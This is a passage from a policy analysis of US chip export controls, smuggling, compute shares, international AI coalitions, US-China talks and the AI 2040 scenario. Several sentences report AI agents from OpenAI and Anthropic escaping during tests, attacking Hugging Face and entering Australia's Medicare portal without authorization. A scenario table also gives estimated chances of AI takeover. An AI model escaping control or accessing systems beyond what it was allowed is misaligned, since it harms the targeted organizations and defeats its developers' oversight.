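Fixed thresholds encourage manufacturers to design products that fall just below them. The 2022 threshold depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers chips with slower connections. BIS dropped that test in 2023. Nvidia then developed the H20, which calculates slowly enough to stay under the limit but has fast memory, making it good at running trained models.

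American law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia. The United States depends more on allies to control the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands also began requiring licenses for some less advanced equipment, and the United States has since courted such supplier countries through coalitions such as Pax Silica. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, the EUV ban holds back SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei, and CXMT, China's leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need to work efficiently.

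Restrictions on chips affect what Chinese developers can buy almost at once. Restrictions on machines affect what Chinese factories can make, often years later.

### Four years of changing rules

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS required licenses for the fastest AI chips | Nvidia designed versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | BIS tightened the thresholds | Nvidia developed the H20 |
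| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing worldwide | BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | BIS required a license for the H20 | Legal sales stopped |
| July 2025 | The government lifted the H20 restrictions | Beijing restricted imports of the H20 |
| January 2026 | BIS began reviewing H200 exports case by case | Beijing admitted only small numbers |
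| November 2026 | BIS restricted remote access to chips in other countries | Beijing threatened countermeasures |

Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, shows that a license to export chips does not guarantee prompt delivery. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the rule that followed, Nvidia could send China no more than half the number it shipped to American customers for domestic use, independent US laboratories had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). AsiaOne reported that a US official said in July 2026 that shipments had begun, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described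 deliveries that month as negligible. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that when the first chips reached China in August, companies had to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

Unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* said that by November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

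The stockpile and revenue figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, it would have earned only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what such chips cost. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or the sources may have exaggerated. The evidence on how many chips reached the mainland is more consistent and suggests tens of thousands.

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly because data centers there rented computing power to customers in China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity.

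The November rule reverses that advice. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will give companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit covers chips already installed, and data centers that were serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, unless the user is an American company.

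The new rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one. It is too early to measure the rule's effect, but Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If he is right, the earlier controls had left an important gap.

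### Estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a widely used estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The center's researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the unknown quantities and records the range of results. They modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies in third countries, buy in bulk, and forward part of each order. The researchers estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent.

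*Diversion and resale* (2026), a newer study by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to that of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains (median 530,000) and the other on the number and size of sellers in China's gray market (median 700,000).

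Public allegations of smuggling to China cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Assuming 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 250,000 if investigators and journalists had noticed 80 percent of all smuggling, and 2 million if they had noticed 10 percent. Epoch AI's best guess of about 25 percent is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which may be easier or harder to detect than smuggled servers.

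Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power allegedly diverted to China. American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. No court has established that the rest went to China. Singapore has separately charged three people with fraud over $390 million worth of servers that officials suspect were diverted.

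Trade statistics provide a check independent of either case. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs offices' figures often differ even for routine trade.

Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was banned. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Before the ban, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s in just over a year, so smuggling could have replaced a large part of the lost supply. But some of the smuggled chips would have arrived without the ban, and the H20 is more useful for running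 models than this conversion suggests.

BIS has few resources to stop chip smuggling. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for export enforcement is about $55 million. CNAS wants chips to include software that can confirm they are not in China. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying distributors and requiring them to use approved shippers. Both measures would work better with help from Malaysia and Singapore, where American inspectors have no general authority.

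### The American and Chinese shares of compute

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, about 3 percent of world compute, would raise the Chinese share to about 8 percent.

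Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of compute at 11 percent, but it measures compute by electricity use, which overstates the share of a country with less efficient chips. All these figures could also be too low because so little information is public. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese computing systems include only verified systems and should be treated as a lower bound.

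The gap in compute is very large on any of these measures, but the controls did not cause all of it. American cloud companies were already the largest buyers of AI chips before October 2022, and they have since spent far more than their Chinese competitors. The Chinese government is also responsible for part of the shortage, because it could admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong at any time. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips have already passed the American controls. If there really are 600,000 of them, their combined computing power is nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025.

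### What a four-month lag can show

Edwards and Emberson estimated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four months. People often use this lag to judge export controls, because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models. Critics say the lag proves the controls have failed, while supporters say China would be level or ahead without them.

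Neither conclusion follows, because the effect of the controls is the difference between the present lag and the lag that would exist without them. If Chinese developers would otherwise be one month behind, the controls account for three of the present four months. If they would be four months behind anyway, the controls have had no effect on the lag. The controls could also have shortened the lag, if a shortage of chips pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods.

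The lag measured in 2026 is also weak evidence of what strict enforcement would achieve, because it reflects leaky controls and copying. Chinese companies trained their models partly on chips they bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. CNAS found hardware information for 22 notable models developed entirely in China, and only two of them used Chinese chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed them to buy. Chinese developers also learn from the output of American models, which doesn't require chips above the export threshold.

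Open models and Chinese models are also different groups, since American and French companies release open models and a Chinese company may keep its best system private. The lag is based on test scores, so it does not show how many customers a developer can serve or how many experiments it can run, both of which depend heavily on compute. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Scarce chips may be one reason, but lower prices and customers' distrust of Chinese services could be others.

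### Chinese chip production

The usual argument against export controls is that they help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

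Huawei overtook Nvidia in a market that Nvidia had largely been forced to leave, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Demand from customers who cannot buy Nvidia chips gives Huawei money and experience, but cannot raise its output much while memory is scarce.

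Some of Huawei's production also depends on foreign supply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) discusses Huawei's stockpile of unfinished processors and TSMC's role in supplying them. Chips assembled from that stockpile count as Chinese output, but they do not show what Chinese factories can make.

The memory shortage may ease sooner than Epoch AI expects. The consultancy Futurum argues in *Escape Velocity* that China is only one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory, and that CXMT is shipping in 2026 the type that South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. Even if China can make this memory, it may not make enough of it. Epoch AI also expects the supply gap to narrow by 2030, so the two forecasts differ more about the next two years than about 2030.

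In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire concludes that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should therefore keep its controls. Tom's Hardware concluded from the same report that controls are harder to justify if Huawei is no threat. The two disagree about what the controls are for. Huawei's weakness makes them unnecessary if the purpose is to protect Nvidia's market, but effective if the purpose is to limit Chinese AI, since Chinese developers have no alternative supplier.

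China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before the 2022 export controls. The controls probably made that effort more urgent, and relaxing them does not seem to have reversed that effect. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, Beijing restricted imports of both. These restrictions are good evidence against the hope that selling chips will keep China dependent on American suppliers. They are weaker evidence that the controls were harmless, since the controls may have caused Beijing to stop trusting those suppliers.

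### Buying time and losing trust

Supporters of controls argue that slowing China gives American developers time to make their systems safe. Opponents argue that the controls convince Beijing that the United States wants to keep China down, which makes cooperation on safety harder. *Racing to the Precipice* allows both claims to be true. In its two-team version, the most safety the leader can choose and still win is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Controls increase the lead if they slow China, and they increase the enmity if they damage trust.

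Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. If controls doubled the lead without affecting enmity, the risk could fall to 20 percent. If they raised the lead to only 0.3 and enmity to 0.8, the risk would be about 62 percent, slightly higher than before. In this model, controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead proportionally more than enmity and the leader uses the larger lead to improve safety.

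There is some evidence of lost trust. Beijing called the November rule a typical case of economic coercion, according to a CNN report in HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. But Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their earlier meetings in 2026 had produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. Four years of controls have therefore not prevented talks, though they may have made each side less willing to accept limits that depend on the other's honesty.

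### Controls as a substitute for a treaty

Even perfect export controls would not restrict the leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents escaped during tests in 2026, train their models on chips they can buy without an export license. Each company's closest competitor is usually another American company, so slowing China does little to reduce the pressure they put on one another. A treaty skeptic who proposes export controls instead has to assume either that American developers are already careful enough or that domestic law will restrain them.

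Hardware controls also cannot recover a model once it has left its developer. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of some model weights, but BIS never enforced it and the November rule repealed it. The chip rules do not stop a foreign group from misusing an open model or running a stolen one on modest equipment.

The strongest argument for export controls over a treaty is that the United States can impose them without China's consent. They raise the cost of large training runs in China now, while the treaty that MIRI's researchers want may never exist. Controls may also give China a reason to negotiate, because the United States can offer access to chips in return for limits on dangerous training. The legal scholar quoted by HeadTopics thinks semiconductors may be the most valuable asset in which the United States still has the advantage.

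Chinese companies want the chips. According to CNA, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. But the Chinese government, which would sign the agreement, has been turning H200s away, so American negotiators might have to offer newer chips. Those would do more for Chinese AI if the agreement failed, so the offer would be safer if inspectors could track them, as some proposals for a US-China deal would require.

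The United States has already used some of this leverage for other purposes. Trump allowed the H200 sales after trade negotiations, and the published conditions included a tariff but no limit on what Chinese companies could train. The United States also banned H20 sales in April 2025 and permitted them again in July, and such rapid reversals make it harder to promise access credibly. China has little reason to make lasting concessions in return for a license that this administration or the next could cancel.

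China has leverage in rare earths and other minerals that high-technology industries need. Its rare earth exports to the United States remained about 75 percent below their pre-control level despite the 2025 trade deal, according to CSIS figures cited by HeadTopics. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing had also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November 2026. If the two governments trade chips for minerals, each may regain what the other was withholding without accepting any limit on AI. American leverage will also shrink if Chinese memory production grows as forecasters expect, so the United States is likely to get more in return for chips before 2030 than after it.

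## Partial coalitions and bilateral talks in practice

The United States can restrict its own chip exports, but it cannot write rules for developers in other countries. A partial coalition of states can cover more developers than one country and is easier to form than a global treaty. Its main problem is free-riding, because outsiders benefit from whatever safety the members provide. Outsiders may also take over the work that members give up, which is known as leakage.

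### Nordhaus's climate club

Economists have studied free-riding most closely in climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, high-income countries agreed to hold their emissions 5 percent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012 (*Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, Issues in Science and Technology). The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew without penalty. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a group whose members would agree on a target carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members, which would make it costly to stay out.

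Using a model of the world economy, Nordhaus found that without penalties the only stable coalitions are those whose members do very little. According to a passage quoted in *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015), most countries would join with a fairly low tariff if the target price were no higher than about $50 per ton of carbon dioxide.

A climate club's tariff puts more pressure on outsiders as the club gains members, but a given tariff can only support a limited target. Suppose cutting emissions would cost a country $10 billion a year and bring it $2 billion in benefits at home, so it saves $8 billion by staying out. The club charges outsiders a 3 percent tariff, and the country's exporters bear all of it. If the club buys $200 billion of the country's exports a year, the tariff costs the country $6 billion, so it stays out. If the club grows until it buys $300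 billion, the tariff costs $9 billion, so the country joins. But if the club doubled its target and the net cost of joining rose to $16 billion, the same tariff would no longer be enough.

The example leaves out retaliation, which would make the tariff costly for members too. No government has yet tried a uniform tariff of this kind. The nearest case is the European Union's carbon border charge, which applies to a few goods such as steel and cement and takes account of any carbon price already paid abroad. Turkey, which sells a lot of both to the EU, passed a law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market. The charge was probably one reason for the law, though Turkey also had its own climate targets.

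Iverson (2024) added a second tier to the club. Countries in the second tier must charge a fixed fraction of the average carbon price in the first tier or face tariffs, so first-tier members know that others will match part of any increase. In his model, the stable first tier consists of only the United States and the EU. The arrangement achieves a third of the globally efficient reduction in emissions, which is four and a half times what countries would achieve without coordination. It scores about 0.28 on the Oslo-Potsdam measure. Anyone who compared the club only with the ideal would see a failure and miss the improvement over no coordination.

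### What an AI club could offer or withhold

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI. An international organization would certify countries whose oversight of AI met its standards, and members would refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries. Customs officers would find this hard to apply, because a car or a drug looks the same whether or not an AI system helped to design it. A uniform tariff would avoid that problem but would also fall on companies that have nothing to do with AI.

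Access to chips is the most obvious alternative to tariffs, since few companies make them and nearly every developer wants them. But while tariff relief gives a country money, chips can be used for the training that the club wants to limit, so members would have to check how each newcomer used them. The chips would also have to be good enough to persuade countries to join, and Beijing's refusal of most H200s suggests that second-rate ones would not be.

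A club could also share restricted models, for instance to help members find weaknesses in their own networks before hackers do. Companies control these models, so governments would need their cooperation. The benefit would shrink if outsiders could download models nearly as good. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is courting other countries with open models.

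The EU's AI Act already uses the loss of access to customers as a penalty. Companies therefore have a reason to accept duties that cost less than the sales they would lose. Nordhaus found that trade penalties could sustain a climate club only up to a certain carbon price, which suggests a similar limit here. Reporting incidents and allowing outside tests are cheap for a large developer, so the threat of losing a market might be enough. MIRI's proposed halt would cost a developer most of its future business, and losing some foreign customers would be a small penalty by comparison.

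### What existing groups have done

A coalition can restrain its own members, deny something to outsiders, or prepare a wider agreement. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another, because each requires something different. To restrain its members, a coalition needs rules against things they would otherwise do. To deny outsiders something they want, it must control the supply. To prepare a wider agreement, it has to keep absent countries interested in joining.

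| Group | Members | Duties | Checks and penalties | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | National oversight and reports to other members; no fines | No known change in how a frontier developer behaves |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, with companies taking part voluntarily | Follow an 11-point code and publish reports on it | No audit and no penalties | Twenty organizations published reports in the first round |
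| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founded by institutes from nine countries and the EU | Cooperate on testing | No inspections and no penalties | Several joint tests of models |
| Pax Silica | The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and others | Cooperate on supplies of chips, minerals and energy | No inspections and no penalties | No known limit on AI development |
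| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Forty experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Assess research and exchange views | No inspections and no penalties | A shared forum, but no limits |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Discuss risks and report incidents | None announced | Talks, but no published rules for the channel |

The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only arrangement in the table designed as a binding treaty, but it leaves governments a lot of freedom. They can apply its rules to private companies or deal with the risks from companies in some other way. They can exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention mostly excludes research on unreleased systems. European governments that already enforce the AI Act would have little to change, so the treaty is shallow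 for them in Downs and colleagues' sense. The United States would have to change more. It signed under President Biden, but signing does not oblige a country to ratify. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect and was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

The Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023, relies on public reporting. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the reporting scheme and published the first reports in April 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that described how they test models and manage risks. They all answered the same questions, which makes their reports easier to compare, but nobody audits the answers, and a company can describe what it was already doing. If a company changed a practice because it had to report on it, that would be evidence that the process restrains companies.

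There is better evidence that the network of testing institutes can help prepare for a treaty. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after the American and British institutes had done the same. In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined a model from Meta and learned that small differences in method can affect the results. A later exercise covered AI agents. A treaty that banned models above some level of danger would need tests that give the same result in every country, and the network has started to work on them. However, it cannot delay a model's release, and China was not a founding member.

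The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Its declaration commits signatories to cooperate on secure supply chains but does not itself ban any exports, including chip exports to China. The evidence that allies can deny technology to outsiders comes from the older Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines. Pax Silica does not currently restrict what AI systems its members train, but it could eventually become a club that offers reliable supplies to countries with good AI safety rules.

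The UN's two AI bodies have the widest membership but the weakest duties. The General Assembly created them in August 2025 and limited them to non-military AI. The panel's annual report is meant to inform governments without telling them what to do. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A similar UN panel on climate change published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a framework treaty two years later. But Nordhaus observed that great progress in understanding the climate had not overcome free-riding. A shared account of AI's risks may therefore help start negotiations without producing restraint.

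### The talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China could restrain more of the leading developers than one among any of the larger groups. The two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That possibility also gives China a reason to say little during the talks.

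The first session took place in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American text uses the term "super intelligence". They gave no date for opening the channel and left unclear which incidents it would cover and what each side would disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

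Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their officials were to hold the next session of the dialogue on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that session went ahead or what it produced. The presidents' meeting shows that AI stayed on the agenda, but not that officials agreed on how the dialogue would work.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". This was a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but he did not say what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed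 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The military understanding is poorly documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI should always remain under human control. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Extending this to other major operations would be progress, but the governments have not said what counts as a major operation or how either could check the other's compliance. A commander who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision but doesn't really control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an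 American think tank, told VOA that wartime pressure could push officers toward relying on machines in this way.

The incident channel is more modest and could be useful sooner. An AI agent that escaped from an American company and entered a Chinese power company's network might look like an attack by the US government. A prompt explanation could stop China from retaliating. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to do it.

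The American part of this system is incomplete. If the July attack had hit a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the US government could not have explained it at first, because even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. California's law also did not require OpenAI to report the attack. A hotline cannot make up for poor monitoring inside companies or gaps in national law.

The channel also cannot ensure that governments are honest. A state that had deliberately attacked its rival could use it to blame a runaway agent. The rival would want logs or other technical evidence, but these might reveal how the model works or what the attacker's agencies know. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. But a government that withholds more evidence gives its rival less reason to believe it.

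玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed adding a common scale for grading AI risks to the telephone line. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. Such rules would give the channel a form of enforcement that neither government has announced. Bessent's stated aims included exchanging good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing practices would be easier to share than incident reports because they need not reveal a particular failure.

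Some analysts think the talks mainly help Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said they had achieved China's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If so, China has not yet gained much on chips from the delay, since the United States tightened its chip controls on the day the presidents met. Chris McGuire, a former American security official who favors those controls, said the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

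The channel has also added little so far to the no-treaty baseline. American and Chinese officials could already telephone each other in an emergency. A dedicated channel adds something if each side knows whom to call, what to report and what evidence to bring, but those details remain unpublished. The talks are evidence of preparation for a wider agreement, though there is no evidence yet that they have restrained a developer in either country.

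### Coalitions of middle powers

Some proposals would start without the two leading countries, the United States and China. Middle powers such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea have large economies and skilled researchers but host few of the strongest developers. They could build an advanced model together, bargain jointly with American and Chinese companies, or withhold supplies until both countries accept limits.

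The usual objection is that such a coalition cannot restrain the companies that matter most. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If training is proportional to compute, halving it in all those countries would reduce the world total by only about 9 percent. A joint model could make the coalition's members less dependent on foreign companies, but it would also add another competitor, which *Racing to the Precipice* finds can increase the danger.

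Middle powers have more leverage over hardware than their share of compute suggests, because AI chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. If the Netherlands and South Korea stopped supplying both leaders, expanding large training runs would become much harder within a few years. But they would lose some of their most valuable exports, and the United States could retaliate against allies that depend on it for defense. In Nordhaus's model, outsiders join because a small tariff costs them more than membership does, whereas this coalition would have to impose a very large penalty on two countries that can retaliate.

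A middle-power coalition would have better prospects if it asked for less. Australia learned months late that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. Australia, Canada, Japan and the EU could require any developer that sells in their markets to report unauthorized access by its agents within 72 hours, wherever the agents were running. Complying would take some staff time and embarrass OpenAI, but losing those customers would hurt it far more. The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that a market regulator can at least demand information from developers based abroad. The rule would be weaker against a Chinese developer that gives its models away, because the developer would have no sales to lose and people could still download the models.

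None of this would slow frontier training in the United States or China. But if those two countries ever agreed to limit it, their companies could move some of the work to data centers in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf states. A coalition that already required those data centers to report large training runs would make an American-Chinese agreement harder to evade.

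## Scenarios, simulation games and forecasts of the alternatives

The United States and China have never agreed to slow the development of frontier AI, so estimates of what such an agreement would do depend partly on imagination. Some researchers write scenarios that follow an agreement and its alternatives year by year. Others have people play governments and companies in simulation games, or ask forecasters for probabilities.

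### The deal in *AI 2040*

The most detailed scenario is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, in which a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast rather than a recommendation, and according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), it ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

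In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election. The next year, the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centers declare the chips they have bought, each country inspects the other's facilities, and both stop new training runs while they set up better monitoring. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), by the end of the first year each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. Most other countries then join. Research resumes in 2030, but companies have to make nearly all of it public. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the members pause again for several years of safety research.

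Under the deal, China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's new data centers are where its rival could quickly seize them or force their destruction. A country that broke the deal would therefore lose its newest chips, so the two governments do not need to trust each other. This arrangement is called "mutually assured compute destruction".

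Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains which parts of the scenario are meant to be believable. Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that America "makes only good choices", while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them. In the scenario, China accepts the deal because it too fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind and would gain from a deal that forces the two countries to stay level. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the US government follows the project's recommendations.

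That assumption is reasonable for working out what would happen if the United States adopted the plan, but not for estimating how likely it is to do so. The assumption also covers many decisions after adoption. Americans would elect a president in 2032 and again in 2036, and each administration would have to keep the deal. The Iran nuclear deal lost American support after one change of government.

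### The other plans

The scenario also sketches four other American responses. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI program to gain time. Under Plan C, the leading American company spends part of its lead on safety. Plan D is a race, and Plan S is an indefinite halt to frontier development, much like the one in MIRI's draft agreement.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how the plans would turn out if the United States attempted each of them from early 2029. He also included C+, a version of Plan C with domestic regulation. The table gives his estimates as Hamamoto reports them. "Takeover" means that AI systems seize control and pursue goals people did not intend. The second column shows the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over. The last column shows the range of probabilities that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

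| Plan | Time before AI could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
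| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but was confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He did not score Plan S this way, although the authors say it might be better than Plan A.

They prefer Plan A to a halt mainly because they think a halt would not last. A well-run shutdown, they write, could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so, and safety researchers would have learned less with only older systems to study in the meantime. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that a longer pause gives secret projects more time to succeed. Both objections apply to Plan A too, though less strongly if it reaches its goals sooner. Alexander cites the end of New START and the Iran deal as reasons to finish within a decade or two.

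The authors offer several alternatives, which avoids the habit of reducing the choice to a treaty or a race. They also give their favorite plan a low chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox report a slightly higher range, 5 to 20 percent, but their estimate is for Plan A "or something like it", so the two ranges do not conflict.

### What the authors' estimates imply

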